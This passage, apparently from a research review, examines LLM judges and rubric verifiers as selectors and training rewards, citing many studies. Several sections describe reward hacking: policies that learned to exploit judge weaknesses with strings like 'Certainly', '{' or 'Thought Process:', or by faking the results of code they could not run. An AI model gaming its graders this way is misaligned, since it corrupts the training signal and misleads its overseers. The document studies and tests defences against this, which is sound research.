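Each prompt in Landesberg's main dataset also had a fifth answer, which a model had written badly on purpose. Adding it raised GPT-5's pooled correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21% to 67%, but GPT-5's accuracy on pairs of the four serious answers stayed at 68%. GPT-5 ranked a serious answer above the bad one 98% of the time when neither its marks nor the labels tied.

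Adding one bad answer can raise recovery. In Landesberg's example, the judge can't tell apart four answers with true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, so its recovery is zero. If we add a fifth answer with a quality of 0.10, which the judge always ranks last, a random choice among the five has an average quality of 0.61, while the judge's choice still averages 0.74. Perfect selection still gives 0.90, so recovery rises to 45%.

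Benchmarks that pair answers from different models can overstate judges' ability in a similar way. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that RewardBench pairs responses from different models, so a judge may identify the better one by its formatting or style. The 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of the judge Skywork-Critic differ by only 4% in accuracy on RewardBench, but when they chose among answers from one model, the larger version improved results more than four times as much as the smaller.

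A high score on RewardBench 2, a newer version of RewardBench, also doesn't show that a judge can tell close candidates apart. In one of Landesberg's tests, scoring answers individually achieved 87% recovery on 300 RewardBench 2 prompts but 32% on the mathematics problems.

### Recalibrating, comparing and averaging

A common way to fix a badly scaled score is to recalibrate it, for example by learning that a mark of 80 usually corresponds to a quality of 0.6. Across the five judges, recalibration that kept the marks in order raised the pooled correlation by about 23% on average but lowered recovery by only 0.3 points. Recovery barely changed because recalibration corrected the spacing of the marks, while selection depends on their order. When Landesberg also let the recalibration use answer length, recovery rose by 2.6 points because length broke some ties. But accuracy on pairs fell by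 3.7 points, so length was a poor guide to which answer was better.

Asking the judge to compare two answers directly can reveal preferences that don't show in its separate marks. On 7,000 pairs, GPT-5 tied 60% of the time and achieved 21% recovery when it marked answers separately, but tied 4% of the time and achieved 61% recovery when it compared them directly. The overall recovery was inflated by 500 pairs that included a deliberately bad answer. Better evidence comes from the 3,662 pairs that GPT-5 had marked as equal although their labels differed. Its direct comparisons were right on 78.5% of these, so it could often tell the answers apart.

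The advantage of comparisons disappeared in a stricter test with four candidates, where the judge compared every pair and the answer with the most wins was selected. GPT-4.1-mini's recovery over 100 prompts was 12% with comparisons and 26% with marks. GPT-5's recovery over 40 prompts was 69% with comparisons and 80% with marks. Both judges used more than twice as many tokens for comparisons as for marks. The samples are small, and 80% is too far from the 21% in the main study to be a general estimate of GPT-5's ability. Still, the results show that better choices between two answers don't always lead to better choices among four.

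Other studies also disagree about whether comparisons or separate marks work better. Zhou and colleagues found that comparisons usually worked better for choosing among ten answers, partly because their judges gave many answers the top mark. Comparing every pair takes 45 calls to the judge, while marking each answer takes ten. But *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that *ProofGrader*, a judge that marks each mathematical proof separately, chose better than tournaments of comparisons did, though the tournaments' choices were still better than the average candidate. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, got the best results for the computing power used by combining tournaments with repeated marks. Comparisons therefore seem most useful when a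 judge's marks are coarse or lenient, and less useful when the marks are already informative.

Averaging repeated marks is another way to break ties. When Landesberg averaged five marks from GPT-5 for each answer, the share of prompts with a tie for first place fell from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Marking every answer once, then re-marking only when the top two were close, achieved 51.0% with an average of 7.7 judge calls per prompt instead of 20. Some developers average far more marks. The olympiad mathematics system in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) averages 48 marks per proof, drawn from three judge models, and submits the proof with the highest mean.

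Combining different judges has been less successful. Mahdavi and colleagues averaged several judges' scores to select proofs and generally did no better than the best single judge. Han and Kim's majority vote of five judges had a tau of 0.778, below the 0.889 of the best two. Their three low-cost judges all disagreed with the voter in 15.8% of battles, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. Unusual votes could explain part of that overlap, but any mistakes the judges share would limit what a panel can correct.

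A team can also send doubtful cases to a person or a more expensive judge, but GPT-5's marks didn't identify those cases well. Landesberg simulated this by replacing GPT-5's choice on a quarter of prompts with the best answer according to the labels. Choosing the prompts where GPT-5's top two marks were closest achieved 5% of the possible improvement over choosing prompts at random. Asking GPT-5 for a confidence interval around each mark and choosing the prompts with the widest intervals achieved 26%.

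### Choosing among answers from one model

Teams that use best-of-n selection often sample all the candidates from one model, a setup that Landesberg's main test only partly matches. A pilot study came closer by sampling four answers from Llama-3.3-70B for each of 24 prompts. GPT-4.1-mini judged the answers, and GPT-5.2 supplied the reference labels. The pooled correlation was 0.70, the within-input correlation was 0.29, and recovery was 2%. With so few prompts, the 2% is very uncertain, and it measures agreement with another LLM.

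The benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, called JETTS, provides much more evidence. It includes eight datasets of mathematics, code and instruction-following tasks, with answers from up to eight models. For each task, a judge chose among ten answers from one model. Nine were random samples, and the tenth was the model's default answer, produced by greedy decoding. Zhou and colleagues measured a judge's helpfulness as

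(judge's choice − default answer) / (perfect choice − default answer)

A judge with a negative value does worse than a developer who skips selection and keeps the default answer.

| Selection method | Average helpfulness |
|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 0.177 |
| SFR-Judge 70B | 0.171 |
| Best reward model | 0.113 |
| Self-Taught Evaluator 70B | 0.095 |
| Skywork-Critic 8B | 0.039 |
| SFR-Judge 8B | 0.035 |
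| SFR-Judge 12B | 0.013 |
| Default answer | 0 |
| OffsetBias 8B | −0.020 |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | −0.079 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | −0.107 |
| Themis 8B | −0.149 |
| Random choice | −0.193 |

All ten judges beat random choice, but four did worse than the default answer. Recovery would not show that failure because its baseline is random choice. In these averages, the default answer has a recovery of about 16% and the best judge about 31%, so a judge with a recovery of 10% would look mildly useful but make the product worse.

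The judges helped most with following instructions and somewhat with mathematics, but no judge reliably improved code. For instructions, they helped on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 Turbo graded the chosen answers, but not on IFEval, where a program checks whether the answer obeys the instructions. The judges may partly have chosen answers that another LLM would rate highly.

On two of the mathematics datasets, a developer could also use majority voting, which takes the final answer that most of the ten samples agree on. No judge reliably beat majority voting. *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026) reports a similar result for four answers to each of 30 factual questions. The judge's choices were right on three questions, the majority vote on six and the first sample on four. The one-question difference between the judge and the first sample is too small to show that using the judge was harmful.

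More recent evidence is much more favourable. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, by Zhang and colleagues, tested two judges on medical and scientific questions, with up to 40 candidate answers per question from one model. The judges marked the candidates against a rubric, and a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the chosen ones. In all 32 settings, the judge's choice scored higher than a single answer. The average gain rose from 7.8 points with four candidates to 17.2 with 40. The average candidate was about as good as a single answer, so the gain came from selection.

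Going from four candidates to 40 multiplied the gain by 2.2, close to the factor of 2.1 predicted by the simple normal model of best-of-n selection. There is no sign that the judges began to choose worse answers as the pool grew. But the judges and the grader were all LLMs, and one of the two judges came from the same family as the grader. The judges also had rubrics describing what a good answer to each question should contain. A judge without a rubric will probably do less well on ordinary users' questions.

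Choosing among unfinished answers is harder. Zhang and colleagues had judges score partial answers so that the model could continue the most promising ones. With Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, this lowered the model's score from 55.1 to between 40.5 and 54.8, depending on the judge and the number of partial answers. In JETTS, no LLM judge matched a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained to score the steps of a solution.

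### Mathematics: the better model and the better answer

In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed judges two answers to a mathematics problem and asked which were correct. Large judges identified the better model in every pair of models by choosing its answers more often, and small judges did so in more than 90% of pairs.

LLM judges were less reliable on single problems. When exactly one answer was correct, Llama 3.1 70B judged correctly 66% to 78% of the time, depending on the dataset. Its accuracy also depended on which model had written the correct answer. It could approach 100% when a much better model was right, but often fell below 20% when the weaker model was right. Stephan and colleagues could predict 70% to 75% of judgments from word choice or grammatical patterns alone, which suggests that the judges relied partly on style.

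A preference for the better model's style helps a judge rank models but can make its choices useless. Suppose A alone is right on 20% of problems and B alone on 10%. A judge picks A's answer in 90% of the first group and B's in 20% of the second. It then gets

0.20 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.20

of all problems right from these two groups, exactly as many as a developer who always uses A. The judge correctly identifies A as the better model but adds nothing by choosing between answers. In the actual experiments, the best judges improved on the better model by less than one percentage point on average. A majority vote of the two answers and the judge's own answer did as well or better.

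Judges of whole proofs can benefit from similar shortcuts. Mahdavi and colleagues wrote a rule that called a proof correct only if it contained a row of three dashes and the problem didn't contain the word "triangle". The rule was right on 65% of a test set, ahead of GPT-4.1. LLMs often fail at geometry, so "triangle" identifies hard problems. The dashes identify strong systems, because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, use them to separate sections. Neither clue would help a judge choose among one model's proofs of the same theorem.

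### Current frontier judges

Newer models are much better judges of correctness than older ones. *Reliability without Validity* compared 21 judges on MT-Bench, where experts chose the answer they preferred, and on JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is correct.

| Judge | Released | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.451 | 0.309 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 0.465 | 0.283 |
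| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.489 | 0.875 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 0.511 | 0.841 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.457 | 0.606 |

Agreement with preferences has hardly improved since GPT-4o, while agreement on correctness has more than doubled for the best judges. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, so a team that chose it for its agreement with preferences would have got one of the worst judges of correctness. Consistent with this, Han and Kim found that Claude Opus 5.5 agreed with Arena voters less often than the cheaper Haiku did, but they warn that this doesn't make Opus's verdicts less correct.

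Whether a frontier judge is worth its price depends on how a team uses the verdicts. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that the best cheap judges were not measurably worse than frontier models at deciding whether a proof passed, and cost a tenth to a hundredth as much. The frontier models were somewhat better at ordering proofs by quality. Their rank correlations with human marks were 0.70 to 0.72, compared with 0.62 to 0.68 for the cheap judges. A team that selects the best proof therefore has more reason to pay for a frontier judge than one that only accepts or rejects proofs, but it would still need to check how well the judge orders several proofs of the same problem.

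## Training a model against a judge or rubric

There is a good argument that the evidence about single choices doesn't apply to training. A team that keeps one of eight answers depends on the judge's scores for those eight. A training run combines the effects of tens of thousands of scores, so random errors should cancel, as they do when a developer ranks systems. If so, a judge that is right only 60% of the time would be poor at picking answers but could still train a good model.

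The objection largely holds for random errors but fails for errors that depend on a feature of the answer, because the policy can learn to write answers with that feature.

### How GRPO turns scores into updates

GRPO turns each answer's score into an advantage by comparing it with the scores of other answers in the same group. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, with larger advantages causing larger changes.

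For an answer with score rᵢ, the advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s

where r̄ is the group's average score and s is the standard deviation of its scores. Suppose a judge passes or fails each of eight answers. If only one passes, it gets an advantage of about 2.5 and the other seven get −0.35 each. If six pass, each of them gets only 0.54, while the two failures get −1.6. A pass is therefore worth most when passes are rare, whether or not the answer deserved it.

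The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the advantage as "entirely about the relative value of a completion to its peers". Subtracting the peers' average score removes any credit a judge would get for recognising hard prompts, and that recognition accounted for most of GPT-5's pooled correlation in Landesberg's data.

But when all the answers are about equally good, dividing by s turns small random differences between a judge's marks into full-sized updates. If seven answers get 70 out of 100 and one gets 71, the 71 gets the same advantage of 2.5 as the only correct answer in a group. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty rewards, describes a variant of GRPO that leaves out the division. Many versions also limit how far one update can change an answer's probability (clipping) or penalize moving away from the starting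 model.

### Random errors slow learning

*Rate or Fate?* works out what random errors do to this process. Let t be the share of good answers that the judge passes and f the share of bad answers that it passes. On average, the advantage of a good answer exceeds that of a bad one by

(t − f) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the pass-or-fail rewards. A judge that is right 60% of the time passes 60% of good answers and 40% of bad ones, so t − f is 0.2. When half of the policy's answers are good, the difference in advantage is 0.4 with this judge and 2 with a perfect one. The updates are a fifth as strong but still point in the right direction. As long as t is greater than f, the theory predicts that the share of wrong answers will eventually fall to zero. If f is greater than t, the policy gets worse.

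Training may take much longer if the judge sometimes rejects good answers. According to the theory, the share of wrong answers late in training falls in inverse proportion to the square of the number of steps with a perfect judge, but only in inverse proportion to the number of steps with a judge that makes this error. Cutting the remaining errors to a tenth then takes about ten times as many steps, compared with about three times as many with a perfect judge.

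Experiments partly agree. In one that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which also makes t − f equal to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed. In another study, which used a fixed amount of training and no clipping, random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points depending on the model, so a team can't assume that noise will be harmless for its own model.

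Wrong reference answers are more reliably harmful, because the same error recurs every time the question is used. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) re-examined reports that models learn almost as well from entirely wrong answers as from correct ones, and found that some of the supposedly wrong answers were right. Models trained on answers that really were wrong did 8–10% worse on mathematics than models trained on correct answers. In a task that turns questions into database queries, real annotators' mistakes lowered accuracy by 5–12%.

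A judge's errors are unlikely to be purely random either. Plesner and colleagues, who found that their policy still trained well with 20% random noise in code tests, also replaced the tests with an LLM that read each program and predicted which tests it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best score was 0.871, not far below the 0.900 it reached with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it was 0.704. Each judge was used in only one run, and the two judges differ in how often they err as well as in the kind of error they make.

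### Gains from random rewards

A model's improvement after training doesn't prove that the reward was good. According to Gupta and Joshi, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The theory predicts no improvement from random rewards, since they pass good and bad answers equally often.

Researchers disagree about the cause. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that training activates answers the model has memorised. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) says that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change entropy, meaning how varied the model's answers are. Memorisation is plausible for this benchmark. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Random rewards did little for Llama and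 OLMo models, and some got worse.

Many studies of noisy rewards use Qwen models and old mathematics benchmarks, so some of the tolerance of noise they report may have nothing to do with the reward. Comparing the results with those from a random reward, on a benchmark newer than the model, would help test this. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) includes a random reward that is 1 with probability 0.5 regardless of the answer. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

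### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) splits a judge's score into three parts: true quality, noise, and B, the extra credit an answer gets because the judge is biased toward features such as self-praise. A policy can raise B by using those features more often. Reward hacking occurs when average B rises while true quality stays flat or falls.

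Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) showed in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* how much the outcome depends on the particular error. They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can check every answer, and introduced one error at a time into the checker. The final accuracies below come from Gupta and Joshi's summary.

| Planted error | Result |
|---|---|
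| None | 85.6% correct |
| Random errors at moderate rates | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers written in English | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Learning stalls early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Learning stalls at 64.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Accuracy collapses to 0.6% |

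Wrongly rejecting answers did limited damage because the model could avoid the rejections and still answer correctly. Qwen3, for instance, learned to avoid them by answering in Chinese. Wrongly accepting answers did more damage. When the word "Certainly" triggered the wrong acceptances, the model added it to reasoning that was mostly sound, and since nearly every answer then passed, the model had little left to learn from. When the trigger was "python", the model wrote code it couldn't run and made up the result, and the checker rewarded it.

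To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues calculated the average advantage that answers containing a trigger would have received from a perfect checker. Training collapsed when a common trigger was associated with worse answers, but only stalled when it was associated with better ones. Rare triggers associated with worse answers tended to die out, while those associated with better answers could spread along with them.

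The checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how good the trained policy would be. Egashira and colleagues made the checker accept near misses on only one side of the right answer, which halved the range it accepted. The initial false-pass rate fell, but the policy ended up worse. It had probably learned to overestimate or underestimate.

Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they planted biases in an LLM judge. In eight settings, they gave a bonus to answers with a particular feature, and the policy learned to exploit it in six, after 68 to 478 training steps. On an instruction-following dataset, this took 116 steps when the bonus was for certain words, which were slightly more common in good answers, and 478 when it was for self-praise, which was much more common in bad ones. Training without a planted bias raised the policy's score on HealthBench, a set of medical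 conversations with rubrics written by physicians, from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

These experiments used planted errors, but policies also find errors that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe a run against an ordinary LLM judge in which 94% of the policy's outputs came to contain only the words "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted as a correct solution. In another experiment, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

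### The rise and fall of over-optimised rewards

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this kind of failure in learned reward models. Repeatedly asking people to rate a changing policy is expensive, so the paper used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters. The policy trained against another reward model, and the gold model's scores showed whether the policy was really improving.

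The gold score rose at first and then fell as training continued. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes the initial rise as proportional to the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. Moving four times as far therefore only doubles the improvement, and moving even further makes the answers worse. Researchers later found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model.

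A flawed reward can be useful for a while because the curve rises at first. Selecting or rewarding outputs with ROUGE and BLEURT favored some good text before training on these metrics produced fragments and "universal" translations.

### A more accurate reward model can be a worse teacher

A reward model that always orders the candidates correctly is the best possible choice for best-of-n selection, but Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that it isn't necessarily the best for training. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but the size of a training update also depends on how far apart they are. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to every answer the policy is likely to write, the policy hardly changes.

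They call the spread of scores among the policy's own answers the reward variance, and they prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

This formula sets no upper limit on how long training can take. Even in the best case it allows, training takes ten times as long when the variance is 1,000 times smaller.

In their main experiment, another reward model again supplied the true quality, and they put all the scores on a common scale.

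| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned only from the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66% | 63% |
| Learned only from other models' answers | 0.314 | 59% | 76% |
| True order, scores squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True quality itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward with squeezed scores improved the policy significantly more slowly than less accurate rewards did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, one imperfect reward worked better than true quality. Across the rewards Razin and colleagues tried, the improvement after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The second correlation is negative in large part because of the artificial squeezed reward, and they don't conclude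 that accuracy is harmful. A measure that averaged variance and accuracy predicted the improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94.

Accuracy matters more the longer training goes on. With an imperfect reward, true quality levelled off sooner and could then decline. Some reward models were accurate on other models' answers but not on the policy's own. These trained the policy poorly and tended to cause reward hacking, which is a good reason to distrust benchmarks built from other models' answers. The best reward model also varied from one policy to another.

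The main experiments used RLOO, which, like GRPO, compares each answer's score with others in its group, but doesn't divide by the spread of the scores. GRPO's division should offset some of the squeezing of score differences, but it also amplifies noise. Two code verifiers that were equally good at selection had opposite effects in training, probably in part because of a related problem with how their scores were spaced.

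### Rubrics with a weak and a strong verifier

A rubric breaks the judge's task into smaller questions, which ought to make the judge harder to fool. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues tested how well this works in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. A single LLM, called the training verifier, marked the criteria during training. At regular checkpoints, a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the same answers against the same rubrics, without affecting the rewards.

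The weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of scientific ones. The strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92.1% in both fields. When GPT-4o-mini disagreed, it was usually too lenient, especially in science, where 19.8% of its verdicts wrongly gave credit and 4.4% wrongly refused it.

Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the verifier had begun to credit since the previous checkpoint. They counted a new credit as wrong if all three panel members rejected it.

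| Verifier | Field | New credits that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rise in the share of errors among new credits is more informative than the level. Even if the policy never changed, errors would be overrepresented among new credits, because a verifier that is inconsistent on an unmet criterion will sometimes switch from "no" to "yes". But inconsistency alone wouldn't raise the share by 26 points in medicine. The policy was learning to get credit from GPT-4o-mini without meeting the criteria, and models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

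The weak verifier's scores rose throughout training. On HealthBench, the policy trained with it peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong verifier was still improving at the end.

The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. The verifier accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for something the answer only implied, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. The weak verifier made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions, which suggests that better models make fewer mistakes of the same kinds.

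### What the rubric leaves out

A verifier can apply a rubric perfectly and still reward a bad answer. Suppose a rubric requires an answer to tell the patient to stop taking ibuprofen and see a doctor. If the verifier credits an answer that only says to see a doctor, it has made an error that a better verifier might avoid. If the answer gives both instructions but also recommends a dangerous dose of another drug, the verifier may be right to credit the criterion. The fault is in the rubric, which has no criterion about false additions.

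To separate the two problems, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the final medical policy trained with the strong verifier against the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when judging without them. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

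The likely explanation is that rubrics mostly list things to include. In a sample of 500 rubrics, about 90% of the weight was on criteria that rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% was on checking facts or avoiding faults. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and avoidance criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. This evidence is correlational, and Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train with reweighted rubrics to test the explanation.

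The HealthBench gains may partly reflect the same habit of writing long, complete answers, because the benchmark's physician-written rubrics also put about three quarters of their weight on what an answer includes.

The panel's judgements without rubrics aren't ground truth either, since they come from LLMs and may have their own biases. A simple preference for length can't explain them, because the panel preferred the untrained model's shorter answers. A better verifier roughly halved the loss of overall quality in medicine and reduced it by about four fifths in science, but it couldn't penalise faults that the rubric didn't cover.

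### Predicting which loophole a policy will exploit

An LLM judge may have dozens of weaknesses, but a policy usually exploits only one or two. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which ones. They studied 14 known ways to fool a judge of mathematics answers, such as replying with only "{" or "Thought process:", or claiming that the answer is correct.

They reasoned that training can reinforce a trick only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it, so they multiplied the two rates:

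exposure = answers per step × policy's propensity × judge's false-pass rate

With 256 answers per step, a trick that appears in 4% of answers and fools the judge 63% of the time is rewarded about 6.5 times per step. If it appears in only 0.3% of answers, it is rewarded about once every two steps, even though the judge is just as easy to fool.

Lyu and colleagues did 36 training runs with seven judges and recorded each trick's exposure beforehand. The policy exploited a trick in 12 runs, and the first trick it exploited always had the highest exposure. That trick had the highest false-pass rate in only six of these runs and the highest propensity in only two.

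They also measured how well each quantity separated exploited tricks from the rest in the 24 runs with their four main judges. Chance would produce a value of 0.5.

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.974 |
| Judge's false-pass rate for the trick | 0.937 |
| Policy's propensity for the trick | 0.847 |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 0.379 |

Overall accuracy did worse than chance, meaning that the more accurate judges tended to be exploited more. With four judges, this could easily be a coincidence, and a single accuracy figure can't distinguish between tricks in the same run. A clearer comparison is between one judge and the model its developers fine-tuned to make it. The fine-tuned judge had an accuracy of 0.979 on the policy's ordinary answers, and the policy exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The original model had an accuracy of 0.933, and the policy exploited it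 in one run of three. Fine-tuning had made the judge better at grading real attempts but much easier to fool with a "{", which it accepted on 63% of problems, up from 13%.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the untrained policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. GRPO's formula helps explain this, because few answers pass on hard problems and an accepted trick therefore had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones. Hard problems are often the ones developers most want a model to learn from. Weak code tests cause a similar difficulty, since most of the programs that pass on very hard tasks can be wrong.

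Only 19 of the 174,760 initial answers from the policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, contained any of the 14 tricks. Lyu and colleagues had to make the tricks more common, so they fine-tuned the policy on data with planted examples of them. These examples made up about a quarter of the data in the main runs. In three runs without them, the policy exploited nothing in 300 steps. The researchers later planted two tricks at a time, in at most 3.8% of the data, and exposure correctly predicted which one the policy exploited first in all six runs.

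Exposure also predicts only the first trick. In several runs, a trick that the judge accepted more often later replaced it. An audit like this covers only tricks that somebody has thought of, and a larger policy may learn others.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested defences against exploitable false passes during training, each on one task or a few models, so there is little evidence for any particular remedy.

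**Stopping early.** The training verifier's score is a poor guide to when to stop. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the weak verifier, it was still at or near its highest at the end, well after the panel's score had peaked. They suggest a check that needs no panel. At each checkpoint, the policy writes ten answers to a prompt with the rubric in view, and the check compares how probable the policy finds those answers with and without the rubric. The gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric's demands without seeing it. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's best score. The verifier's score and this gap both depend on the rubric, so neither would reveal a fault that the rubric leaves out.

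**Hiding part of the rubric.** *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves a random selection of criteria out of the reward at each step, so that no single criterion earns credit every time. All answers in a GRPO group are scored on the same criteria, because otherwise their scores would not be comparable. GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 regularly graded the policy on two outside benchmarks. The table gives Claude's best and average scores for an 8-billion-parameter policy, with the average taken over steps 400 to 600.

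| Criteria left out | HealthBench-Hard, best | HealthBench-Hard, late | ResearchQA, best | ResearchQA, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. On ResearchQA, training with the full rubric and stopping at the peak would have produced a much better model than training with dropout to the end. The best scores with and without dropout are close, so dropout's main benefit is that less quality is lost by stopping late. This still helps because Claude cost 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, and a team that checks rarely may miss the peak.

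Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words, which weakens random dropout. If three criteria cover the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time. A variant that groups similar criteria and removes them together improved the outside scores further.

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to repair a rubric before training a model against it. One LLM writes an answer that meets every criterion but is still bad. In one example, the answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, and the rubric checks only the capital. If a separate judge confirms the fault, another LLM revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer approves the new criteria. It repeats this process for up to seven rounds.

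The repaired rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that an LLM wrote directly and 74.0% for the best alternative method. This test used existing answers, so it doesn't show whether the rubrics would withstand a policy trained against them. In the training experiments, which are more relevant, the repaired rubrics produced the best policy in 13 of 15 settings. Of the remedies tested here, this one most directly targets gaps in the rubric, though it can close only the gaps that the attacking model finds.

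**Improving the judge.** Egashira and colleagues alternated their faulty checker with a perfect one. Using the perfect checker once every ten steps was enough to rescue runs that would otherwise have stalled, but preventing a collapse required using it every second step. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers fine-tuned a judge to reject the meaningless strings that had fooled it. This prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge, but a new search found other strings that fooled the repaired judge 9–31% of the time. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the trick that a policy had exploited first, the policy began exploiting a different one only 10 or 20 steps later than before.

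## A validation procedure for scoring single outputs

Educational testers have long dealt with people using tests for purposes they weren't built for. The 2014 *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by the American Educational Research Association and two other professional bodies, rejects the phrase "the validity of the test" because evidence supports a particular interpretation of the scores for a particular use. Evidence that a mathematics test places students in the right courses doesn't justify using it to evaluate their teachers. Anyone who wants to use it that way has to justify the new use, with new evidence if necessary. The same applies to a developer who takes a judge from a leaderboard and uses it to pick answers.

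*Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013) separates the interpretation of a score from its use. The interpretation can be valid even when a particular use is not, so a judge that picks answers badly may still measure average quality well.

### How reliable a score has to be

Testers also ask for more reliability when they use a score to make a decision about one person than when they use it to compare groups. Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences rather than measurement error. Matheson (2019), in *We need to talk about reliability*, reports that the psychometrician Jum Nunnally accepted 0.7 for basic research but wanted at least 0.9, and preferably 0.95, for important applied decisions. Even at 0.9, the typical error in one score is √(1 − 0.9) = 0.32 of the standard deviation of all scores. *Psychometric properties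 of the mock interview rating scale for autistic transition-age youth* applies the same convention, with 0.70 for comparing groups and 0.90 for comparing individuals.

An LLM judge does not always need to meet these thresholds. Nunnally's higher figures were for decisions with serious consequences, and the *Standards* accept less precision if a mistake is easy to correct or if people will use other information to check the decision. Sending a customer the second-best of four answers, for example, is usually a small mistake.

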